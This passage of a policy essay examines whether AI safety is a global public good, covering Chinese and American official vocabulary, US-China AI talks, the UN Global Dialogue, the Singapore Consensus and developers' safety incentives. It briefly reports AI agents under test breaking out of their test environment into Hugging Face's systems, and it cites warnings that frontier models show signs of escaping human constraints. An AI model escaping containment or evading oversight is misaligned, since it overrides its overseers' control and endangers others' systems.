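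The word for safety is harder to translate, because 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". In the Action Plan, the official translators used "safety" for it in the heading of the tenth proposal ("AI safety") and "security" in the text below ("data security"). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led for China's World Internet Conference, often uses "safety and security" together. Its list of risks includes models that nobody can interpret, weak supply chains and the security of computing power.

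A Chinese official who endorses AI *anquan* may therefore mean protection against accidents, hackers, foreign suppliers or unwanted content. The distinction between safety and security, which matters in the West, is also hard to see in Chinese. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, many observers took it as a change of policy, but a translator has to add an explanation for Chinese readers to see that the name changed.

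The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held an unofficial dialogue on AI since 2019. In August 2024 they published a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions, which they updated in January 2026. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a China Focus prize essay, Yaqi Li called the glossary a modest contribution of the kind that survives political disruption. Li also found that no mechanism brings the definitions into the work of the American standards agency.

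### The warning in *Qiushi*

During 2026, Chinese party media wrote more openly about AI escaping human control. In January the *People's Daily* published a conversation about superintelligence, Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI"). Zeng Yi, one of the two speakers, had signed both the Venice statement and the Manhattan Declaration.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A few days later, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Zhong Yan's commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong compared the agents to a student who bursts out of an exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers. The commentary cites Nobel laureate Geoffrey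 Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans lose control of AI completely. It also cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk.

That month Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He hoped AI would promote common prosperity and maintain common security. One of his four recommendations was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. The others concerned open innovation, exchange between civilisations and better global governance.

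Qing Yuan (2026) gave the strongest warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in the print edition of *Qiushi* on 16 November. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk that an outlet this authoritative had used.

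Sheehan's judgement about the warning's prominence is persuasive. The warning is a single sentence in a long essay, but the editors evidently did not regard it as a slip. Eleven days later they put the essay's first part on their website as a separate article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), with the sentence intact. An essay in *Qiushi* does not commit the government to anything, but officials can learn from it which ideas they can safely express.

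Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* never used the term "public product", which Chinese officials applied to AI as something to be shared out. The closest passage recommended that countries develop tools for detecting risks, tracing software flaws and identifying deepfakes, and share them as open source. Qing Yuan argued that better sharing was needed because flaws in widely used open-source models had harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and differing national disclosure rules had slowed the response. This is a fairly exact description of an underprovided public good.

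### Concern about risk or a bid for leadership

Foreign observers disagree about whether Chinese officials are worried about advanced AI or see the subject as a chance to lead, and there is evidence for both views.

The *Qiushi* essay supports the first explanation. The journal's main readers are party officials, and a warning written in Chinese for them would be an odd way to impress foreign governments. Xi has also raised the matter directly with Donald Trump. According to the Chinese account of their talks in September, described in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI and said that it must always remain under human control. The introduction to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS),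 recalls that many experts on both sides had similar worries about where AI was heading. Their discussions covered loss of control, cyber threats and biological risks.

China has also imposed rules on its own companies. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) judged that China had been quicker than the United States to adopt AI laws and set requirements for public chatbots. These rules cost companies money, so they are better evidence of concern than speeches are. But they are weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because the government also uses them to control chatbots' answers about politics.

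Other evidence suggests that China is seeking leadership. Another essay from Tsinghua CISS says China advocates the view that "AI safety is a global public good". The scientists in Venice used this wording, but the Action Plan did not, so the essay may show how easily the two claims become mixed. The essay describes China's position as a narrative that challenges Western dominance, and explains that China does not want a few nations to monopolise the governance of risk. This is a frank account, from a leading Chinese university, of how China uses the phrase in diplomacy.

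Zhong used the break-in at Hugging Face in a similar way. After explaining the danger, Zhong blamed it on the American preference for letting the market guide AI, and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation. This contrast presents China's approach as the sensible middle. Chinese leaders also speak more competitively to domestic audiences. Werbach quoted Xi urging the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and cited a 2025 Chinese policy framework that treats AI as a new focus of international competition.

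The two explanations are compatible, because a government can fear losing control of AI and also notice that its rival has left a leading role vacant. A better test is whether China has offered to limit its own most dangerous work, and there is little evidence that it has. Qing Yuan proposed that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. The essay mentions safety red lines that nobody may cross, but not where they are or who would check. Starting with less sensitive subjects is reasonable when two powers distrust each other, so the proposal does not show that the warning was insincere, but it suggests that in late 2026 the fear had not yet changed what China was asking other states to do.

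### How American officials moved away from "safety"

The American government's vocabulary has changed more than China's. The title of President Biden's 2023 executive order included "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy", and American diplomats used almost the same words in the title of a 2024 UN resolution. Later that year the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Biden's officials spoke of risks that countries shared, but generally did not call safety a global public good.

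Trump revoked the executive order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. In February Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By December the international network had also removed "safety" from its name.

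The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised that winning the AI race would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". It directed agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The plan treated work in these bodies as a contest for influence, although a rival's work there could also benefit Americans if AI safety is a global public good.

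Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The American delegation took the same position at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. The China Focus essay describes the Security Council meeting, where China endorsed multilateral oversight, as a reversal of the two countries' roles from two years before. That description is accurate for the United States but overstates the change in China, which had already published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023.

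Li also argued in the essay that "safety" implies shared vulnerability to a common risk, while "security" implies a competitive advantage. The contrast is useful but does not fit the American institute well, because its new name contains neither word. The government also did not abandon technical work on catastrophic risks. The Action Plan supports research on interpreting and controlling AI systems and gives the government a role in testing frontier models for dangers to national security. Werbach found that officials had narrowed their safety work to cybersecurity and alignment, the problem of making systems act as their creators intend. They dropped much of what the old vocabulary had covered, such as bias and privacy. The remaining work was close to what the scientists in Venice meant by AI safety, but officials now justified it as protection for Americans.

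The earlier vocabulary had not produced open cooperation either. Werbach noted that the Biden administration tried to delay China's frontier AI through export rules while it worked on safety at home. In his account, Biden's officials saw a race that a country could lead but perhaps never win, while Trump's officials see a race with a finish line. Both sides have more reason to manage risks along the way if the race has no end. If the winner takes everything, a precaution is not worthwhile if it means losing the lead.

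### The White House Accord

In autumn 2026 American officials took up AI safety again, this time mainly as a matter between the government and American companies. On 29 September companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 3 December 2026) reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

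The administration uses "Super Intelligence", the term in the accord's title, for AI of every kind, while researchers use it for a system far more capable than any human. An executive order signed the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to adopt the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord can therefore apply to systems already on sale.

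The companies have agreed to pay for auditors and safety staff, which is a bigger commitment than the signatories of the Manhattan Declaration made. They did so without a treaty and without the government having to call safety a global public good. But a company that misses a deadline will have broken a promise, not a law, and nobody outside the United States has a say in the standards. An auditor's report might reassure American officials without giving Chinese officials any reason to trust it.

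### Talks under two names

The two governments now hold talks on AI. The Chinese and American teams discussed it in September 2026 during negotiations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi visited Washington a few days later. Afterwards each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed, the American one in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

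| | The American account | The Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

The two governments' accounts match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese government wrote "AI" each time. The difference does little harm here because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It could matter more if the two sides ever negotiated limits on superintelligence in the researchers'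 sense, since they would first have to agree on what the limits covered.

Both governments wrote of risks, benefits and incidents, without mentioning a public good or the rest of the world. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but thought the planned incident line could help the two governments get into the habit of talking.

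Xiao explained in *Beyond the AI Race* why such a line could be useful even between rivals. A malfunctioning AI system can look like one that is attacking, and it acts so fast that officials have little time to find out which it is. A government that can ask the other side what happened is less likely to retaliate over an accident. Each side gains from this whether or not it cares about the other. The arrangement resembles the coordination problems that Barrett thought states solve fairly easily, although a government must still be willing to tell the truth about its own failures.

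Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of the new dialogue. Because the Treasury Secretary speaks for the talks and the September round took place alongside trade negotiations, the same officials can exchange concessions on AI risk for concessions on tariffs or chips. That may help them reach a bargain, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the safety talks.

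Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to deal with its risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. They also discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it. The next day Bessent said both had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends the principle Biden and Xi accepted for nuclear weapons in 2024.

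The Trump administration rejects global governance but is thus willing to make bilateral arrangements about the same risks. It objects to international bodies having authority over American AI. The China Focus essay, written earlier in the year, had suggested that a bilateral framework might not emerge while Trump was in office. The two countries have since agreed on one, and apparently neither needed to describe AI safety as a public good to do so.

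### Chips, sovereignty and what each vocabulary permits

A new American rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for the advanced AI chips they use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed chips and export controls among the large disputes that the leaders left unresolved.

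If AI is an international public good, these controls shut much of humanity out of something that belongs to everyone. Qing Yuan made a version of this argument. The essay cites World Bank figures that put a few rich countries' share at 87% of large AI models and 91% of AI venture capital. It accuses "individual countries" of widening the gap through export controls and exclusive clubs, and argues that the resulting distrust holds back work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that zero-sum policies make countries less able and less willing to help govern AI.

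The claim that AI safety is a public good leads less directly to a verdict on chip restrictions than the claim that AI itself is one. Limiting access to chips could protect everyone, including people in China, by reducing the number of developers able to build a dangerous system. But a country that loses access has less reason to share what it learns about risks, and may hurry to make its own chips. Deciding which effect is larger requires evidence, and officials who say only that AI is a public good do not address that question.

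Chinese officials can speak of sharing AI with the Global South while keeping control of whatever they consider strategic. The Action Plan calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, so a government can still withhold technology it declares sensitive. China has also restricted exports of rare earths, which electronics manufacturers elsewhere depend on.

American officials can use the language of a race to justify either selling chips or refusing to sell them. Werbach quoted Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who wanted American models on American hardware to do as much of the world's AI work as possible. On that view, selling chips abroad makes other countries dependent on American technology, while withholding the best ones keeps a rival behind. Officials would find it much harder to justify giving China a safety technique in the same terms, even where a Chinese accident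 could harm Americans. Xiao observed that talk of a race makes it difficult to propose cooperation without appearing to give up an advantage.

The two governments are closer on sovereignty than their speeches suggest. China wants AI to be governed mainly through the UN, but Qing Yuan also insisted that each state may choose its own form of regulation. The United States rejects the UN's authority over AI outright. Both positions are hard to reconcile with the international inspections that an agreement on mutual restraint would probably need.

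## How other governments and international organisations respond

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every government could attend, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the meeting, wanted it to start "transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good", according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), published by the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. Like the Chinese government, he used the phrase to describe AI itself, and he mentioned safety as something to ensure in the process.

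The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first. In UN usage, this term means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and regulate AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Developing countries make up most of the UN's membership, so their priorities probably explain much of the difference.

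### What seven governments and blocs treat as shared

Official texts from 2025 and 2026 show how governments' views of the shared good vary with their position in AI. Five of the seven texts below are speeches from Geneva, taken from the United Nations' transcripts of the first day, *Setting the Scene*, and the second, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Software produced both transcripts, so their wording may differ slightly from what the speakers said.

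| | Text | Shared good | Request to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Roberto Viola, European Commission, 7 July 2026 | Safe and widely accessible AI | Commit to AI that serves all humanity, and base rules on evidence |
| United Kingdom | Seema Malhotra, minister, 7 July 2026 | Knowledge of AI's capabilities and risks | Use the UN to build common evidence and put agreed principles into practice |
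| Singapore | Josephine Teo, minister, 7 July 2026 | Knowledge of risks, and ways of testing for them | Develop safe AI industries and learn from one another |
| India | Kirti Vardhan Singh, minister, 7 July 2026 | AI's benefits and a say in its governance | Close gaps in capacity first |
| Brazil | Statement on AI by the BRICS leaders, whom Brazil hosted, July 2025 | Access to AI | Put the UN at the centre and help developing countries build capacity |
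| African Union | Africa Declaration on AI, Kigali, April 2025 | Computing power, data and skills | Invest, including through a proposed $60 billion fund |
| United Arab Emirates | Omar Al Olama, minister, 6 July 2026 | Access to AI infrastructure | Spread access widely and let the UN help shape AI |

None of the five Geneva speeches contains the phrase "public good". The speakers described something everyone should share, usually something their own government could supply or badly needed.

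The EU can supply rules, and Viola offered to share its experience of writing them. European law, as Viola described it, intervenes only where a risk is too high. European companies already have to follow these rules, so they would gain if other countries adopted compatible ones. Britain, which set up the first state institute for testing frontier models, can supply evidence. But Malhotra spent more of her speech on aid: AI tools in more than 40 African languages, support for 13 laboratories, and a maternal health service that has reached millions of mothers in Kenya. She was addressing a hall full of delegates from developing countries, and British officials stress other things elsewhere.

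Singapore has no frontier developer to protect. It brings rivals together, works with international standards bodies on methods for testing generative AI, and hosts a yearly meeting of AI safety scientists.

The United Arab Emirates has money and energy to invest in AI. Al Olama argued that avoiding technological tyranny requires wide access and decentralisation, and offered his country's investments in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America as an example. Such investments reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies, but a country that rents computing power from a Gulf investor still depends on a foreign supplier. Saudi Arabia's minister complained that two countries held 90% of the world's AI computing power, then made a similar offer.

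India has many engineers and users but far less computing power than the United States or China. According to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026), Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed three principles at the AI summit in New Delhi in February: data sovereignty, transparent "glass-box" safety rules and clear human values. India is willing to share knowledge about risks, but its Permanent Mission to the UN has asked the UN's new scientific panel on AI to stay out of political negotiation and not to prescribe policy.

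Brazil warned the New Delhi summit about AI's dual nature, but the statement it steered through a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, was mostly about development and access. IANS's *PM Modi urges BRICS to collectively pursue responsible use of AI* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same BRICS summit that AI must not become a "club". The most capable models are already close to what economists call club goods, which many people can use at once but whose providers can restrict who has access.

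African governments have been the clearest about what they lack. Uganda's minister said in Geneva that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Rwanda's minister said that 49 African countries and the African Union had adopted the Kigali declaration. Lesotho, which chairs the African Union's committee on communications technology, asked for open models, data and standards so that countries could lower their costs and adapt AI to local needs.

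### The equity argument

Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, summed up what many developing countries want as "capacity before compliance". The argument for this starts from how few countries build AI. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, told the session on safe and secure AI, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. She added that the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%.

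The countries with the computing power also produce most of the evidence about safety. They have more influence over which risks researchers measure, which tests count and which institutions may certify a system. Bogantes Zamora pointed out that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text, so a model could pass a test in English and still be dangerous in a Creole or Indigenous language. She added that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

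Complying with safety rules also costs poorer countries more. Testing and auditing require specialists, laboratories and reliable electricity. Malawi's minister said his country lacks the scale to meet the same high standards as others and so faces "an impossible choice" between taking unacceptable risks and being left behind. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned that weaker states may have to adopt a dominant framework that does not fit their circumstances or lose access to data, trade and investment.

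Delaying AI also delays its benefits. The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" because of what it could do for health, schools and farming. A government that expects AI to save lives in its clinics will not want to wait for a perfect safety regime. Its leaders can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still ask for something in return for compliance. Pakistan's minister asked for shared computing power, open-source models, progress on a Global Fund for AI and a part in writing the standards. Chad's minister asked for cooperation that takes account of what each nation can afford, an idea with a long history in climate law.

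This argument is more persuasive for some rules than for others. Requiring developers to test the most capable models before release places almost no burden on Malawi, because nobody there builds such models. Rules for those who use AI are a much greater burden, since they apply to ministries, hospitals and small firms everywhere. Restrictions on exporting chips or releasing models openly can also hold back poorer countries directly. When officials call all of these rules "safety", they give poorer countries a reason to resist even the ones that would protect them with little burden.

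Some states without frontier AI support rules rather than seeing them as a barrier. The Prime Minister of Eswatini told the Dialogue that voluntary principles were not enough and called for enforceable rules that auditors could check. Bahrain is leading exploratory work towards a global treaty on AI risks. Binding rules may attract small states like these because they have little other power to influence large companies.

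Several proposals try to combine safety with access. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* suggested that the first two Dialogues produce both a framework for evaluating frontier AI and a framework for capacity and access. Those who cared more about one framework would then have a reason to accept the other.

Rich countries could also have a selfish reason to help pay for poorer countries' contributions. In the weakest-link example with ten states, full participation was worth 3 to each state and a contribution cost 1. Suppose contributing costs one poorer state 2 because it must first build institutions that the others already have. It should contribute only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will is at least two in three. If the nine split half of its cost, each pays about 0.11 and the required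 chance falls to one in three.

This reasoning applies only if a poorer state's participation matters to everyone's safety. For now it often does not, because the most dangerous models come from a few places. However, Gill warned that developers may move to countries with weaker oversight. A country without AI laboratories could also become important by hosting large data centres.

### Universal language and unequal responsibility

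Postcolonial critics raise an objection that more money would not settle. They argue that saying humanity shares a danger can obscure who is creating it. The companies and governments that lead AI development are also well placed to decide what "safety" means for everyone else.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac applied postcolonial thought to AI in *Decolonial AI* (2020). One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tried out its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before using them in richer countries. They argue that people with weak legal protection served as test subjects for a technology that others would profit from. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, an international civil society network, similarly said in Geneva that companies may collect data about people with poor internet access and experiment on them, while those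 people have no way to say what they want from AI governance.

Some observers thought the Dialogue might help. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* described it as a response to growing inequalities of power, and the choice of its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, as a move away from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings. But co-chairing the Dialogue gives the two countries no control over what frontier developers do.

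The main reply to the postcolonial criticism is that poorer countries are exposed to accidents they did nothing to cause. Kenya's minister warned that the Global South could go on consuming technologies it had not shaped "while bearing risks and harms they did not create". He was arguing for affordable computing power and fair financing, but exposure to those risks also gives Kenya a strong interest in how safely others build AI. Qatar's minister said that the dangers of insecure models cross borders. If a developer's mistake led to a pandemic, countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most, so their governments have good reason to support strict rules for developers, even rules they had no part in writing.

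The two positions can be reconciled, because economists define a public good by who benefits from it, which leaves open who should pay. A government can agree that AI safety benefits the whole world and still insist that the companies and countries creating the risk bear the cost. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to texts that describe responsibility as shared without dividing it up. Guterres avoided this problem in Geneva when he asked companies to accept "responsibility equal to their power".

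### How UN bodies use the phrase, and what they gain

The UN's current work on AI goes back to the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. The Compact's public-good language concerns "digital public goods", meaning open-source software, open data, open AI models and open standards that respect privacy and do no harm. This usage is about access, since people may freely use these goods. The UN's advisory body on AI, which reported in the same month, applied public-good language to pooled scientific knowledge, and Tammsaar's speech extended it to AI as a whole.

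Guterres argued for AI safety in Geneva without using the phrase "global public good". He called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways of checking them, because "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test it. Without that agreement, he said, a patchwork of rules raises costs and protects no one. His reasoning is close to the weakest-link argument, and it gives governments a clearer reason to act than the phrase does.

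UN bodies have their own interest in whether people describe AI safety as a global public good. If no single country can supply something that everyone needs, somebody has to organise the supply, and the UN is an obvious candidate. Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, said that the UN has "one unparalleled comparative advantage", the legitimacy that comes from having every country as a member. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue also calls the UN a "distinctive convening platform".

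An organisation first gains a mandate. The Compact committed states to creating the Dialogue and the scientific panel, and a General Assembly resolution established them in 2025. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the 40-expert panel. UN Geneva's *AI Governance* lists the Compact in its timeline as the source of the UN's authority in this area. Agencies can then compete for a share of the work. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) offered the results of the agency's 2025 meeting as a contribution to the new Dialogue, and quoted ITU's deputy head on the "huge hunger" for inclusive AI governance.

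The second is a proposed Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Guterres promised to send the General Assembly his recommendations for it. According to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Annalena Baerbock, President of the General Assembly, expected the fund to exist by the next Dialogue in 2027 but gave no figure. She said the discussion was also about giving the UN itself better technology as part of its internal reforms. Most of what the fund would buy, such as computing time, is rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. There may be good reasons to pay for it, but they concern fairness and development rather than the underprovision of a public good.

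A mandate can also improve an organisation's reputation. Baerbock said that the Dialogue would show that the United Nations was "not lost in the past". Because the UN can gain in these ways, its use of public-good language is weak evidence that its members have accepted the idea, though this does not make the idea wrong. UN bodies also risk duplicating each other's work. A UN official told the Dialogue that they were running 623 AI initiatives, of which only 87 involved more than one body.

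Universal membership matters where one careless country could endanger the rest, or where governments need common definitions. It matters much less for a technical breakthrough, which a few well-equipped laboratories could achieve without every country taking part.

### A common baseline for safety

Bogantes Zamora led the Dialogue's discussion of safe and secure AI with Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society. They focused mainly on how to prove safety. Bogantes Zamora said the world needed a common way to prove that people were following AI principles, rather than more principles. Finlay added that a safety standard set by a few "is not accountable, and it is not safe".

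Costa Rica proposed a modest first goal of "minimal viable interoperability", under which countries would keep their own laws but agree on common terms, risk categories and incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue. They would also test models in many languages and later recognise one another's audits. This is largely a coordination problem, because countries gain from using the common terms.

Aligning AI rules is harder than it looks, because officials can agree on a word and still require different things. A Japanese official reported that when his government compared the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with a Southeast Asian framework, it found far more in common than in conflict. But Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said that when his company used AI to match the requirements of different rules, it found that "transparency" meant being able to explain a model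 in an international standard and keeping logs and other evidence in EU law.

Two months later Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, asked for more. They wanted developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, and to publish their safety protocols. They also proposed three steps that the UN could take at once:

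- It could give the scientific panel a formal channel into the Dialogue, since scientists and diplomats currently work on separate tracks.
- It could assemble a common baseline for safety from existing texts, including the OECD's principles and the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024.
- It could create a trust fund so that poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups can attend.

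The trust fund addresses one part of the equity argument by paying for delegates' travel, which costs far less than computing power and would give more countries a say in what counts as safe. But a delegate without technical staff at home would still struggle to challenge a frontier developer's evidence.

It is doubtful that governments share the co-leads' priorities. The co-chairs' summary lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None is about testing frontier models. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the meeting, and agreement among so many was likely to be general.

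### The Singapore Consensus and research that rivals can share

Scientists who met in Singapore in May 2026 made a narrower version of the public-good claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that July, argues that rivals can share some safety research because they give up little or no competitive advantage by doing so (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It calls such research an "area of mutual interest" and urges leading powers and companies to share information "for the global public good".

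More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of government AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. The four scientists who convened the 2024 Venice meeting all sat on the steering committee, so the Consensus is partly the work of people who already held this view. It is more than a repetition of the Venice statement because engineers from competing companies also took part, although this did not commit their employers to anything.

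The argument rests on self-interest. A developer that has found a way to detect dangerous behaviour gains if its rivals use it too, because a rival's accident could harm the developer or turn the public against AI. Sharing the method is in its interest if this gain exceeds the advantage it gives up. In terms of the earlier inequality, the Consensus looks for cases in which a government or company gives up so little by contributing that it needs little concern for others to do so.

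Bengio and colleagues compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison is helpful but too favourable to AI. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, and investigators examine every serious crash. Even under that pressure, two Boeing employees deceived the American regulator about the flight-control software of the 737 MAX, as the company admitted in 2021. No regulator has comparable power over frontier AI across the world, so its developers have less reason to be frank.

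It is harder to decide which research belongs in the category. Bengio and colleagues include certain verification methods, risk management standards, risk evaluations and the thresholds at which a developer should act, but exclude sensitive intellectual property. They draw on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), in which Bucknall and colleagues examined whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues singled out verification and shared protocols as promising. The case for sharing evaluations is weaker, because a developer can use a demanding test of hacking skill to train a model to hack better.

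Research on open models could reduce the conflict between wide access and control over misuse, and so between the two public-good claims. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Their priorities include filtering dangerous material out of training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove later, and finding methods that make a model permanently forget what it has learned about weapons. If these worked well, governments could support wide access with much less risk of misuse.

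The Consensus leaves policy outside its scope, which limits what it can achieve. Sharing finished results costs little, but someone must first fund the research, and Bengio and colleagues note that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces spending on safety. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, they judge the science comparatively mature and see the main obstacles as a lack of common standards and adoption. Even with access to shared research, a company can decide not to pay for safeguards.

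## How companies and civil society respond

Economists would expect a company to spend too little on safeguards because others share the benefit. In 2026, however, the heads of the largest American developers asked for limits on their own industry. Some critics suspect these executives want rules that suit them, and civil society groups disagree about what to demand instead.

### What safety is worth to a developer

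Some safeguards pay for themselves because customers want models that follow instructions and protect confidential information. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* how to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. They trained the systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models more helpful, which contributed to ChatGPT's success. Other companies also adopted the method.

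Few customers will pay more for a model because it passed a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and failing the test may delay the model's launch. Companies therefore have the least commercial incentive to pay for protection against catastrophe, where AI safety comes closest to being a global public good.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says companies can strengthen one another's incentive to contribute to AI safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few do so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in those practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Olson called private rewards for contributing "selective incentives", and thought that large groups rarely act without them.

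This incentive works only for practices that recruits or customers can see. Amodei also concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this a bad bargain because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

### What companies share and what they keep

Large developers publish a lot of safety research. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for examining the inner workings of some of its smaller models. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program that tests models for deception and other unwanted behaviour. That year OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. These tools and findings are free, and one company's use of them doesn't leave less for others.

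Developers share other information only among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats, flaws in their models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. A warning that circulates only among members is a club good. The rest of the world still benefits when those companies fix a flaw, but a smaller or Chinese developer whose model has the same flaw may never hear of it.

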